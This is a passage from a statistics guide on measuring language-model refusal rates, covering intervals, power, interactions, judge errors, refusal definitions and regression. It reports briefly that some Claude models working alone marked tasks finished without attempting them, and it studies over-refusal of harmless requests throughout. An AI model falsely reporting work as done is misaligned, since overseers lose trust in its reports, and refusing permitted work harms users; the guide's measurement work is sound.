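The usual approximation, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, works badly in small cells. For one refusal in ten replies, it gives an interval from −9% to 29%. For no refusals, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never refuses. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the approximation on simulated evaluations with known true rates. Even with 100 observations, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

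Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, a better approximation, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all refusal rates as equally likely. For three refusals in ten replies, the Wilson interval runs from 11% to 60% and the Bayesian interval from 11% to 61%. Both are slightly narrower than the exact interval, which tends to be wider than necessary. The choice matters little here, since all three are about 50 points wide. Free software, such as the Python library described in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), can calculate the exact and Wilson intervals.

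### Comparing two cells with Fisher's test

*Fisher's exact test* compares two small cells without any approximation. Suppose each cell has five replies, with five refusals in the first and one in the second. If the factor made no difference, the same six refusals could have fallen anywhere among the ten replies. There are 210 ways to choose which six of the ten are refusals, and the test counts how many of them produce each possible table:

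| Refusals in first cell | Refusals in second cell | Ways |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 50 |
| 3 | 3 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 50 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |

The p-value is the total probability of all tables that are no more likely than the observed one. Here those are the first and last rows, so the p-value is 10/210, or 0.048. Four refusals against none also give 0.048, but four against one give 0.21. With five replies per cell, a result is therefore significant only if the cells differ by at least four refusals.

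With ten replies per cell, a gap of six or more refusals is always significant. A gap of five is significant only if one cell has no refusals or the other has ten. Five refusals against none give a p-value of 0.033, but six against one give 0.057. In the running example, cells A and E differ only in purpose and have seven and three refusals, which gives a p-value of 0.18.

Fisher's test is conservative with small cells because few tables are possible. If both cells have a true refusal rate of 40%, it gives a false positive about 1.3% of the time, well below the intended 5%. Bowyer and colleagues suggest a Bayesian comparison instead. Under their assumption that all rates are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the refusal rate is higher in A than in E is about 96%. That assumption makes very large differences between cells quite plausible, so a researcher who expects most prompt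 features to have small effects should be less confident that A's rate is higher.

### From a true difference to a number of replies

Suppose the true refusal rates are 30% for one level of a factor and 50% for the other. With ten replies in each cell, Fisher's test has a power of only about 5%, which is the total probability, under these rates, of all the tables that would give a significant result.

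A main effect in the running example compares 40 replies with 40, and the normal approximation is good enough for planning at that size. With an average refusal rate of 40% and no real difference, the standard error of the gap would be √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 40), or about 11 points. The observed gap must exceed 1.96 times this, about 21.5 points, to be significant. Since the true gap is 20 points, slightly fewer than half of experiments will find a significant gap, which makes the power about 45%. Fisher's test would have somewhat less power.

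Researchers often aim for 80% power. The number of replies needed on each side is

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two true rates and *p̄* is their average. The first term in the brackets sets the gap required for significance at the 0.05 threshold. The second adds a margin so that 80% of experiments exceed that gap. For rates of 30% and 50%:

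1. The average rate is 0.4, so the first term is 1.96 × √0.48, or 1.358.
2. The second term is 0.84 × √(0.21 + 0.25), or 0.570.
3. Their sum is 1.928, and its square is about 3.72.
4. Dividing by 0.2² gives 92.9, so the researcher needs 93 replies per side.

In the running example, each side of a main effect has four cells, so 24 replies per cell, or 192 in total, are enough. The next table gives the same calculation for other gaps, with rates centred on 40%.

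| True gap | Replies per side | Replies per cell, eight cells |
|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 23 | 6 |
| 30 points | 41 | 11 |
| 20 points | 93 | 24 |
| 10 points | 376 | 94 |
| 5 points | 1,506 | 377 |

Halving the gap between two refusal rates roughly quadruples the number of replies needed to detect it. A gap of a given size takes fewer replies to detect when refusals are rare or nearly universal, because they then vary less from reply to reply. Detecting a rise from 5% to 15% takes about 141 replies per side, compared with 376 for a rise from 35% to 45%.

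Gelman and Carlin (2014) note in *Beyond Power Calculations* that power is 80% when the true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero. When refusal rates are near 50%, reaching that power takes about 4/gap² replies per side, where the gap is the difference in refusal rates written as a fraction. A gap of 20 points, or 0.2, needs about 100 replies per side.

### Planning with matched requests

If the researcher shows each request in both versions, the calculation uses the variances from the previous section. Miller gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions, and it works equally well for two versions of a prompt:

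number of items = 7.85 × (between-item variance + within-item variance / *R*) / gap².

The constant 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², calculated from the unrounded values, and *R* is the number of replies to each version of an item. With the variances from Jordan's experiment on Claude Opus 5 (973 and about 1,630 squared points), detecting an average effect of 20 points takes 52 items with one reply per version, or 23 items with ten. Detecting an average effect of 10 points takes 205 items with one reply per version, or 90 with ten.

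A matched design with one reply per version needs 52 replies per side, fewer than the 93 calculated earlier, because matching removes the differences in how often the model refuses each request. With ten replies per version, it needs 23 items, or 230 replies per side. Treating replies as independent can therefore make the required number too high when each version gets one reply, or too low when each gets many.

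The same formula gives the smallest effect that a fixed set of items can detect with 80% power. In Miller's example of 198 questions, raising the number of answers per question from one to ten lowers that effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Multiplying an interval's half-width by about 1.4 gives the same quantity. The interval for 40 matched items with one reply per version had a half-width of about 16 points, so the smallest detectable effect is about 23 points.

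### Why an interaction needs so many more replies

An interaction compares two differences, so its estimate includes the noise from both. Gelman (2018), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, calculates how much noise this adds. Let *N* be the total number of replies, divided equally among the cells, and let σ be the standard deviation of a single reply scored as 0 or 1. At a refusal rate of 40%, σ is about 0.49. The average of *m* replies has a variance of σ²/*m*, and subtracting one average from another adds their variances.

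- A main effect subtracts the average of one half of the replies from the average of the other half. Its variance is σ²/(*N*/2) + σ²/(*N*/2), or 4σ²/*N*, and its standard error is 2σ/√*N*.
- An interaction between two factors divides the replies into quarters. Each quarter's average has a variance of σ²/(*N*/4), and the four variances add up to 16σ²/*N*. The standard error is therefore 4σ/√*N*, twice as large.

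For the 80 replies in the running example, the standard error is about 11 points for a main effect and 22 for an interaction between two factors. Multiplying by 2.8 gives the smallest effects the experiment can detect with 80% power, which are about 30 and 60 points. For an interaction of 60 points, a safety purpose would have to raise refusals by, say, 65 points when the model works alone and by only 5 with a user present. The 10-point interaction from the introduction has a 95% interval from about −29 to +49 points, so the experiment provides almost no information about it. An interaction among all three factors has twice the standard error of a two-factor interaction.

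Detecting an interaction as large as a main effect requires four times as many replies as detecting the main effect, because the standard error falls with the square root of the sample size. An interaction half as large as the main effect requires 16 times as many. In a follow-up, Gelman (2023) compares three cases, each with a main effect of 20 points. The last column applies these cases to a refusal experiment in which detecting the main effect requires 186 replies.

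| Effect under each level of the other factor | Interaction | Sample relative to the main effect | Total replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 25 points | 10 points | 16 times | About 3,000 |
| 10 and 30 points | 20 points | 4 times | About 750 |
| 0 and 40 points | 40 points | The same | About 190 |

The figure of 16 holds only if interactions are half as large as main effects. When several readers asked Gelman what justified this assumption, he replied that it was a reasonable starting point and that the right value depends on the application. The ratio varies a great deal between refusal experiments. In the running example, the main effect of purpose is 35 points and its interaction with autonomy is 10, so the interaction would need 49 times as many replies. In Bose's experiment with the painting groups, naming the experiment had no average effect but an interaction of 18.8 points. It is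 safer to decide how many percentage points an interaction must be to matter, and calculate the sample size from that.

Researchers often end up with too little power when they add a second factor to a successful experiment and keep the same number of replies per cell. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, calculates that if the original two-cell experiment had 80% power, the follow-up has only 51% power to detect the interaction, even if the new factor completely eliminates the original effect. If the new factor reduces the effect by 70%, each cell needs about four times as many observations to reach 80% power, so a two-cell experiment with 100 observations in total requires a four-cell follow-up with 800.

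The way the factor levels are coded also affects the precision of the estimated coefficients. If a regression includes an interaction and codes the levels as 0 and 1, the coefficient for purpose is the effect of purpose at the zero level of the other factor, estimated from only half the replies. Coding the levels as −0.5 and +0.5 instead makes the coefficient the main effect of purpose. In Gelman's simulation of 1,000 observations, the standard error was 0.89 with the first coding and 0.63 with the second.

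### Significant results that exaggerate

Low power also exaggerates the effects that researchers find. Suppose the true gap is 10 points and the researcher collects 20 replies per side. The standard error is about 15 points, so the result is significant only if the observed gap is about 30 points or more, which is at least three times the true gap.

Gelman and Carlin propose two measures of this problem. The *exaggeration ratio* is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. The *Type S error rate* (S for sign) is the proportion of significant estimates with the wrong sign. The table gives both measures for a true gap of 10 points, using the normal approximation and refusal rates near 40%.

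| Replies per side | Power | Smallest significant gap | Average significant gap | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 43 points | 52 points | 11% |
| 20 | 10% | 30 points | 38 points | 5% |
| 40 | 15% | 21 points | 27 points | 1% |
| 100 | 30% | 14 points | 18 points | 0.1% |
| 376 | 80% | 7 points | 11 points | Almost none |

With 20 replies per side, the exaggeration ratio is nearly four, and one significant result in 20 has the wrong sign. Gelman and Carlin argue that a significant result is less impressive when it comes from so small an experiment, because only an unusually large error could have made it significant. A researcher who gets such a result may nonetheless find it more impressive because the experiment was small.

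Whether a sample is too small depends on the size of the effect. Gelman and Carlin discuss a survey of 2,972 people in which 56% of the first children of the most attractive parents were girls, against 48% for other parents. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.015), but earlier research on births suggested that any real difference was well below one percentage point. Even if it were a full point, a significant result from a survey of this size would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would be about eight times too large on average.

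Lakens and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, doubt that these measures help researchers design studies, although they find them useful for teaching. For tiny effects, they prefer to test whether an effect exceeds a minimum size. To warn about exaggeration, they prefer either the critical effect size (the smallest estimate that would be significant) or an estimate adjusted for selective reporting. Researchers can calculate the critical effect size, shown in the third column of the table, without guessing the true effect.

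Gelman defends the measures in a reply printed with Lakens's earlier blog post, *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”* (2025). He says they describe what happens when researchers select results for significance, which he rarely does in his own work. Both approaches lead to the same decision for a small refusal experiment, because twenty replies per side are too few to measure a 10-point gap, even if the result is significant.

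Small samples are a long-standing problem in language research. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined published claims that one model was more accurate than another on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. The smallest test had 147 examples, enough to detect an improvement of about 5.3 points with 80% power, but the average claimed improvement was 1.7 points. Two tests with more than 1,700 examples each were also too small to detect the usual improvements reliably. Most of the papers reported no significance test, and Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the comparisons had adequate power. That estimate relies on predictions of how often the models agreed, because most of the models' original answers were unavailable. Refusal experiments usually look for larger differences, but they often have far fewer observations.

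### Planning the experiment

Suppose the researcher in the running example wants to know whether a safety purpose raises refusals, and has not yet collected any data. The following steps determine how many replies to collect.

1. Choose the smallest difference that matters. A team that would rewrite its prompts for a 20-point increase in refusals but not for a 5-point one can plan for 20 points. Gelman and Carlin warn that a difference can be important without being plausible. If similar prompt changes have usually moved refusals by 5 points, an experiment planned for 20 will probably find nothing, and any significant result will be an exaggeration. The researcher should therefore calculate the power for several plausible effects as well.

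2. Run a pilot to learn about the noise. A few replies to each version of 10 or 20 items will show the approximate refusal rate, how much the items differ, and whether any prompts are broken. If the model refuses everything or nothing, the researcher should change the requests before going further, because the factor has little room to show an effect in at least one direction. The pilot is a poor guide to the size of the effect. With ten replies per side and a true gap of 20 points, a pilot could easily show 40. The researcher would then collect 23 replies per side, which gives only about 28% power to detect the real gap.

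3. Calculate the number of items and replies, using the formula for matched requests if the design has them. If the design includes an interaction that matters, calculate its sample separately and use the larger number. Add a few replies to replace any that fail for technical reasons.

4. Simulate the whole experiment, including the planned analysis. Formulas leave out complications such as unequal cells, very low refusal rates and effects that vary between items.

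5. Compare the result with the budget. If the experiment is too expensive, reduce what it tries to find out before reducing the number of replies.

For the fourth step, Card and colleagues describe a general method that takes only minutes on a laptop and can be adapted to refusals. The researcher writes a short program that gives each simulated item a refusal probability and an effect, with about as much variation as the pilot showed. The program then draws a refusal or an answer for every planned reply and runs the planned test. It repeats this 1,000 times, and the estimated power is the proportion of simulated experiments with a significant result in the right direction. If the true power is 80%, this estimate has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, which is precise enough for planning.

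The researcher should then repeat the simulation with an average effect of zero. If the test is significant in much more than 5% of runs, the analysis is wrong, perhaps because it treats replicates as independent items. The program can also record the average size of the significant estimates, which shows how much exaggeration to expect.

Some researchers calculate power after the experiment from the effect they observed. Card and colleagues advise against this, and so do Gelman and Carlin, because any error in the estimate carries over into the calculation. For example, a difference that is large by chance makes the experiment look more powerful than it is. Calculating power afterwards is useful only if the assumed effect comes from other evidence.

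### What to cut when the budget is short

An experiment with only 80 replies cannot reliably detect a main effect of 20 points. A researcher who cannot collect more can use fewer levels, test fewer factors or make fewer claims.

Testing fewer levels of a factor gives each level more replies. If the purpose factor has four levels, each gets 20 of the 80 replies, and the experiment can detect a difference between two purposes only if it is at least about 43 points. With two levels, each gets 40 replies, and the smallest detectable difference falls to about 31 points. The researcher should keep the two purposes that differ most in the respect being studied, as long as they are otherwise alike. Intermediate levels can wait until the extremes show a difference. Dividing 80 replies among four models likewise leaves only 20 for each.

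Cutting a factor does little to improve precision if the total number of replies stays the same. Removing the affected model from the running example would leave four cells of 20 replies, but the effect of purpose would still compare 40 replies with 40, and the standard error of a two-factor interaction would not change. The cut would make comparisons between individual cells more precise and leave fewer prompts to write. Cutting a factor is worthwhile if that factor makes each reply expensive, for example by requiring a simulated workplace, and the researcher can spend the savings on more replies. The conclusion then applies only to the level of the factor that the researcher kept.

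Making fewer claims requires no extra replies. The researcher can name one main effect as the purpose of the experiment and describe everything else with intervals, without concluding whether an effect exists. In an experiment with 80 replies, the first claims to drop are those about interactions and single pairs of cells. Testing fewer comparisons also lowers the chance of a false positive, which makes the remaining result easier to interpret.

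Keeping every claim and accepting 40% power is reasonable if the researcher will publish the estimate and its interval whatever they turn out to be, since some information is better than none. If only a significant result will lead to a publication or a decision, the experiment will usually fail to produce one, and any significant estimate it does produce will exaggerate the effect.

### When a small experiment is enough

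Some prompt features have effects large enough to detect with ten replies per cell. If the true refusal rates are 10% and 80%, Fisher's test on two cells of ten has about 84% power; at 20% and 80%, it has about 64%. Weidener and colleagues found a difference of this size between benign and dual-use biology prompts on Grok 4.20. An experimenter who cares only about differences this large doesn't need hundreds of replies.

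A small experiment can also show that a behaviour exists. If a model refuses 15% of the time, ten replies have about an 80% chance of including at least one refusal. One clear refusal of a harmless request proves that the model can refuse it, and a developer may want to investigate even without knowing the exact rate. Finding no refusals in ten replies is only weak evidence that the model never refuses, because the interval for the refusal rate is still wide.

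Gelman tells students to simulate before collecting any data, but he makes an exception for very cheap studies. His example is a company that has run many similar tests and can reuse the design because it expects the next effect to be about as large as the earlier ones. A refusal experiment may qualify if the team has tested the same kind of prompt change before. When replies cost almost nothing, it can also be easier to collect several hundred than to work out whether 50 would be enough, although writing enough different requests still takes effort.

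Small experiments are also useful for choosing what to study next. A researcher with five possible factors might run a 16-cell fraction with five replies per cell, then run a new experiment on the factor with the largest estimated effect. The largest of five noisy estimates is probably too high, so the second experiment should use new replies and a sample large enough to detect a smaller effect. The researcher should also keep the estimates for the other four factors, since a real effect of 20 points could easily have looked like zero.

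## Scoring replies as refusals

A person can read a few dozen replies and label the refusals, but researchers often use software that searches for typical refusal phrases, or a second language model that labels each reply. The person, software or model that assigns the labels is the *judge*. A judge makes a *false positive* by labelling an answer as a refusal, and a *false negative* by labelling a refusal as an answer. If these errors are equally common at every level of a factor, they make the factor's effect look smaller. If they are more common at one level, they can create a false effect, hide a real one or reverse its direction.

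### Error that shrinks an effect

If *r* is the true refusal rate, the judge will on average report

observed rate = *r* × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − *r*) × false-positive rate.

Suppose the true refusal rates in the running example are 55% for a safety purpose and 20% for a general one. Suppose also that the judge misses 20% of refusals and mislabels 10% of answers as refusals, whatever the purpose.

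- Safety: 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 48.5%
- General: 0.20 × 0.8 + 0.80 × 0.1 = 24%

The true effect is 35 points (55% versus 20%), but the observed effect is 24.5. The observed difference equals the true one multiplied by *Youden's J*, which is 1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate, or 0.7 here. Interactions shrink by the same factor. Detecting the true 35-point gap with 80% power requires 29 replies per side, whereas detecting the observed 24.5-point gap requires 60.

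Medical researchers have the same problem when they misjudge which patients responded to a treatment. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* describes the bias towards zero as predictable if the errors are independent of the treatment and of other errors. Even then, the bias holds only on average, and in a small experiment a few random mistakes can push the estimate either way.

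### Error that invents an effect

Suppose that autonomy has no effect, so the true refusal rate is 40% with or without a user. In both conditions, the judge wrongly labels 5% of answers as refusals. With a user present, the model explains its refusals, and the judge labels 95% of them correctly. When the model works alone, it often stops without explanation, and the judge labels only 60% of its refusals correctly.

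- With a user: 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 41%
- Alone: 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 27%

The model seems to refuse 14 points less often when it works alone. Collecting more replies would only narrow the interval around this wrong estimate. If the judge recognised refusals better when the model worked alone, working alone would falsely seem to raise refusals.

Some refusals are silent. Souly and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5, when working alone, often called the tool for reporting a task as finished without attempting the task.

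A judge's overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulated a drug trial in which the true regression coefficient for the effect on side effects was 1.0. Random labelling errors reduced the estimate to about 0.62, while a more accurate annotator who undercounted side effects only among treated patients reduced it to 0.37. Errors can also cancel out in the overall rate. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) works through the algebra for a measurement that is too high in one group and too low by the same amount in the other. If a judge overstates refusals by 5 points at one level and understates them by 5 at the other, the overall refusal rate is correct but the effect is wrong by 10 points.

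Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that judge models reversed the difference between two models in real data. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge model scored it 12.7 points lower and another scored it 11.5 points lower. Both confidence intervals excluded zero. The judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Judge errors could similarly distort a comparison between two versions of a prompt if one of them changes how the model words its refusals.

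### Correcting for known error rates

A researcher who knows the judge's error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

*r* = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate).

For the safety purpose above, this gives (0.485 − 0.1) / 0.7, or 55%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, with error rates estimated from replies that people have also labelled. The confidence interval must also account for the uncertainty in those error rates.

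The error rates must be right for each level of the factor. When Fiedler applied a single set of error rates to both models, the first judge's estimate of the biology gap went from −12.7 to −33.0 points, even further from the truth. Separate error rates avoid that bias but make the estimate less precise. If the researcher hand-labels 20 refusals and 20 answers for each purpose, the half-width for the effect of purpose grows from about 20 points to about 37, by the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use. That takes 80 hand-labelled replies, as many as the running example contains. In an experiment of that size, it is better to read every reply and use the judge model only as a check.

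### What counts as a refusal

Even a perfect judge needs a rule for replies that are neither full answers nor plain refusals. The rule is part of the estimand.

| Reply | If it counts as a refusal, the rate measures how often | If it counts as an answer, the rate measures how often |
|---|---|---|
| Partial answer | The user does not get all the requested work | The user gets none of the requested work |
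| Clarifying question | The first reply does not contain the work | The model declines, as opposed to asking for details |
| Counter-offer of another task | The user does not get the work they asked for | The user gets no help of any kind |
| Task abandoned without a stated refusal | The work is missing, whatever the reason | The model openly declines |

Researchers differ on which replies count as refusals. Jordan labels partial answers and clarifying questions separately, and counts an offer to do a different task as a refusal but the same task with a different framing as compliance. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if it stays on the topic of a harmful request but leaves out the usable details. Under Jordan's rule, that reply would probably be partial. *Refusal Steering* (2025) describes Chinese models that respond to political questions by changing the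 subject, leaving out information or repeating the official position. A rule that requires an explicit refusal would count all of these as answers.

Suppose that, out of 40 replies for each purpose, the safety prompts get 16 refusals and 10 partial answers, and the general prompts get 14 refusals and 2 partial answers. If partial answers count as refusals, the effect of purpose is 25 points (65% against 40%). If they count as answers, it is 5 points (40% against 35%). Dropping the partial answers gives an intermediate effect of about 16 points, but it leaves 30 safety replies and 38 general ones, and the purpose itself has influenced which replies remain.

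The judge must look at the work as well as the final message to tell an abandoned task from a completed one. Inability and technical failures need their own labels. Jordan found that GPT-5 mini returned no visible text when the limit on reply length was below about 2,000 tokens, because its hidden reasoning used up all the tokens. If one level of a factor makes a model reason for longer, counting empty replies as refusals would create a false effect on the refusal rate.

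### Searching for refusal phrases

Phrase matching takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but its errors depend on how a model writes. Jordan compared it with two judge models on 7,664 prompts from public benchmarks. For GPT-5 mini, phrase matching gave a refusal rate of 32.8% and the judges gave 20.9%, because this model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, phrase matching gave 7.0% and the judges gave 11.5%, because Opus words its refusals conversationally. The gap between the two models was therefore 25.8 points by phrase matching and 9.4 points by the judges.

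Other comparisons also found errors in both directions. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), people labelled 200 replies from 32 models, and a list of 31 phrases missed 41 of the 94 refusals. A model trained to recognise refusals agreed with the human labels about as well as the people agreed with one another. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, the study of a cybersecurity competition, phrase patterns counted more refusals than people did. The paper treats its refusal rates as upper bounds but considers the direction of the differences between groups valid, which requires similar error rates across the groups. The patterns include warnings about misuse, which a model may well add to a helpful answer about an "exploit", so some of the reported gap between prompts with and without attack words could come from the scoring.

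Phrase matching does better on simple tests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 90.0% agreement with human labels on replies to XSTest, which mixes safe prompts that look unsafe with truly unsafe ones. WildGuard, a trained classifier, reached 96.3%. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends phrase matching on the same test, partly because LlamaGuard-3, a safety classifier, found fewer refusals in fine-tuned models. But that comparison uses phrase matching as the baseline, so it can't show which method was right. On a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions, phrase matching found fewer refusals than LlamaGuard-3 (0.4% against 3.2%), probably because base models rarely use standard refusal phrases.

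### Refusals that the model did not write

A request can fail because the provider's separate classifier stops it before or during the reply, because the model writes a refusal, or because an output filter removes the finished text. On Jordan's screening prompts, the classifier blocked 794 requests to Opus 5 and the model wrote 790 refusals, so about half of the apparent refusals came from the classifier. On OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the classifier's share was 73.7%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini had no classifier blocks.

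The refusal rate should include all three layers if the experiment measures what a user experiences, but a classifier block is a separate outcome if it measures the model's own behaviour. A prompt factor can affect the model and the classifier differently, since a phrase that makes the model more likely to comply may contain a word that triggers the classifier. Jordan used the providers' stop reasons and error codes to tell the layers apart, and analysed only the replies that the models wrote. An experimenter who does this should still report the number of blocks in each cell.

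Filters around the models also complicate comparisons between them. In RefusalBench, 99.8% of the strict refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same policy code, and Weidener and colleagues attribute those refusals to the service used to access the models. The safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) tests proprietary models through their makers' services, but tests open-weight models without safety classifiers. A difference between the two groups therefore reflects both the models and the filters around them.

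### When two judges disagree

Disagreements between two judges show which replies are hard to score, but those replies may not be spread evenly across conditions. When Jordan tested the door-in-the-face technique on requests from public benchmarks, the judges disagreed on 18.3% of replies to direct requests and 11.1% of replies that followed an earlier exchange. Dropping the disputed replies would have removed a larger share of the replies to direct requests.

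Jordan's main rule keeps every conversation in the analysis. It counts a reply as compliance only if both judges label it as complied, and treats a disputed, partial or missing label as non-compliance. Disputes therefore lower a condition's compliance rate, so Jordan repeated the analysis under four other rules: drop disputed replies, accept either judge's "complied", use only the first judge, or use only the second. The effect on Opus 5 stayed between 35.7 and 37.7 points. The estimates for eight of the nine models kept the same sign throughout, while the estimate for Gemini 3 Flash ranged from −3.3 to +1.2.

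The share of prompts with mixed outcomes was less stable. When Jordan resampled GPT-5.6 Sol's replies to prompts it had earlier refused, this share ranged from 1.1% to 29.1%, depending on how disputed replies were scored.

*Worst-case bounds* show how much the disputed replies could change the measured effect. On Opus 5, the judges disagreed on 3.0% of the direct replies and 2.8% of those after a refused larger request. To find the smallest possible effect, Jordan counts every disputed direct reply as compliance and every disputed reply in the other condition as non-compliance. Reversing these choices gives the largest effect. The bounds are 33.5 and 39.3 points, which differ by the sum of the two disputed shares. On Gemini 3 Flash, the judges disagreed on 25.0% and 20.2% of replies, and the bounds are −27.2 and +18.0 points, so the direction of the effect is unknown.

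These bounds don't account for chance or for mistakes that both judges make. The bounds for GPT-5 mini exclude zero, but the confidence interval for its effect includes it, running from −1.8 to +12.5 points.

### Conversations with several branches

Scoring is harder when the evaluator model that plays the user can return to an earlier point and try again, as in the UK AI Security Institute's study. Each attempt is a *branch*. Imagine a conversation with three:

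1. The evaluator asks for training examples, and the model refuses.
2. The evaluator goes back, explains why the research matters, and the model refuses again.
3. The evaluator goes back once more, promises that a person will check the examples, and the model writes them.

Souly and colleagues report three counts, which would give three different refusal rates for this one conversation:

| Count | Result | What it measures |
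|---|---|---|
| Last branch | 0% | Whether the model still refuses at the end |
| Any branch | 100% | Whether it refuses at least once |
| Average over branches | 67% | The share of attempts that it refuses |

If the evaluator always tried again after a refusal and stopped at the first success, the last-branch rate would be zero no matter how often the model had refused. The any-branch rate rises with the number of attempts. A model that refuses each attempt independently with a probability of 30% refuses at least once in 30% of conversations with one branch and 66% of those with three. The average also depends on when the evaluator stops.

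A factor that changes the number of branches can therefore change all three rates without making the model more or less willing to comply. In the institute's autonomous condition, the evaluator had to wait longer before going back, which probably meant fewer branches. Researchers should report the number of branches in each condition and score the first branch alone.

### A scoring procedure

1. **Write the labels first.** Use separate labels for full answers, partial answers, refusals, clarifying questions, counter-offers, unattempted tasks, provider blocks and technical failures. The researcher can merge labels later but can't split them without rereading the replies. Name the main rule for merging them before looking at the results.

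2. **Hide the condition from the judges.** This was easy for Jordan because every conversation about an item ended with the same request, and the judges saw only that request and the reply. In the running example, the request itself states the purpose. The judges can instead read a neutral description of the work, such as "write 20 training examples", and the replies in random order. Some replies will still reveal the condition by mentioning it.

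3. **Use two judges from other model families.** Neither should come from the company that made the tested model. Jordan used judges from two different companies for every model, which makes shared mistakes less likely but doesn't exclude them.

4. **Label a sample by hand from every cell.** Include replies on which the judges agree. Jordan labelled 100 replies blind and matched the judges on 81 of the 89 they agreed about. In seven of the eight mismatches, the judges had called a reply declined that Jordan read as compliance. But all 100 came from the initial screening, so this check could not show whether the error rates differed between the experimental conditions. Small samples also leave room for large errors. If a judge recognises all ten refusals in a sample, it may still miss up to 31% of them. A second person should label some of the same replies, since people disagree too, especially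 about partial answers.

5. **Report the main comparison under each reasonable rule.** Give the counts for every label as well, so that readers can apply their own rule. If the effect is 25 points when partial answers count as refusals and 5 when they don't, the researcher should say that the safety purpose mainly produced more partial answers.

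## Analysing and reporting small cells

Suppose the researcher in the running example repeats the experiment with a new request and gets more extreme results. The model refuses all ten times in cell A and never refuses in cell H. The last column gives the 95% Wilson interval for each cell's refusal rate.

| Cell | Purpose | Affected model | Autonomy | Refusals out of 10 | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
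| A | Safety | Itself | Alone | 10 | 72% to 100% |
| B | Safety | Itself | With a user | 6 | 31% to 83% |
| C | Safety | Another | Alone | 7 | 40% to 89% |
| D | Safety | Another | With a user | 4 | 17% to 69% |
| E | General | Itself | Alone | 3 | 11% to 60% |
| F | General | Itself | With a user | 2 | 6% to 51% |
| G | General | Another | Alone | 2 | 6% to 51% |
| H | General | Another | With a user | 0 | 0% to 28% |

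A paper should print this table, because readers can use the counts to check every later calculation or try a different one.

### Differences in percentage points

The simplest analysis subtracts one refusal rate from another. The safety cells contain 27 refusals in 40 replies and the general cells 7 in 40, so the main effect of purpose is 50 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 31 to 69. Working alone adds 25 points (4 to 46). The refusal rate is 20 points higher when the affected model writes the examples (−1 to 41). These intervals use the normal approximation, which is acceptable with 40 replies on each side. They apply only to this request, because all the replies are repeated responses to it.

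The approximation again fails for single cells, giving an interval of zero width for the 100-point difference between A and H. Bowyer and colleagues mention a better method, Robert Newcombe's hybrid score interval, which combines the distances from each observed rate to its Wilson limits. For A and H, those distances are 28 points each, so the lower limit is 100 − √(28² + 28²), or about 61 points, and the upper limit is 100.

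For A against B, the same method gives a difference of 40 points with an interval from 4 to 69. Fisher's test, which is more cautious in small cells, gives a p-value of 0.087. When two reasonable methods give different answers about significance, the researcher should report the interval and treat the result as uncertain.

### A logistic model

A regression estimates all three effects together and can include other variables, such as the item. *Logistic regression* suits refusals because its predictions always stay between 0% and 100%. It works with the *odds*, the probability of refusal divided by the probability of an answer. For this data set, the fitted model without interactions is

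log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −3.30 + 2.76 × safety + 1.28 × itself + 1.59 × alone,

where *p* is the probability of refusal and each variable is 1 if the description applies and 0 if it does not. For cell A the right-hand side is 2.33, which corresponds to a refusal rate of 91%. For cell H it is −3.30, or about 4%.

A coefficient is a change in the logarithm of the odds of refusal. A safety purpose adds 2.76, which multiplies the odds by e^2.76, or about 16. The 95% interval for this *odds ratio* runs from about 4.5 to 56. A 10% refusal rate would rise to about 64%, and a 50% rate to about 94%, so an odds ratio of 16 does not mean that refusals become 16 times as common.

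Most readers find percentage points easier to understand. To convert, the researcher predicts every cell's refusal rate under each purpose, subtracts one rate from the other, and averages the differences. Here the average is 50 points, which matches the simple subtraction because the design is balanced.

Whether there is an interaction also depends on the scale. The fitted model has no interaction term, yet it predicts that working alone raises refusals by 37 percentage points in cells C and D and by 12 in cells G and H. A paper that reports an interaction, or the absence of one, therefore needs to state whether it used percentage points or log-odds.

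### When a cell contains only refusals or only answers

The model above runs without trouble, but adding every interaction gives it eight coefficients for eight cells. Fitting it then means matching each cell's refusal rate exactly, which for a cell with ten refusals in ten replies requires an infinite log-odds.

Logistic regression finds the coefficients that make the observed replies most probable. In cell A, a log-odds of 5 gives ten refusals a probability of 93.5%, and a log-odds of 10 raises this to 99.95%. The probability keeps increasing with the log-odds and never reaches a maximum. This happens under *perfect separation*, when a combination of factors predicts the outcome without exception in all or part of the data set.

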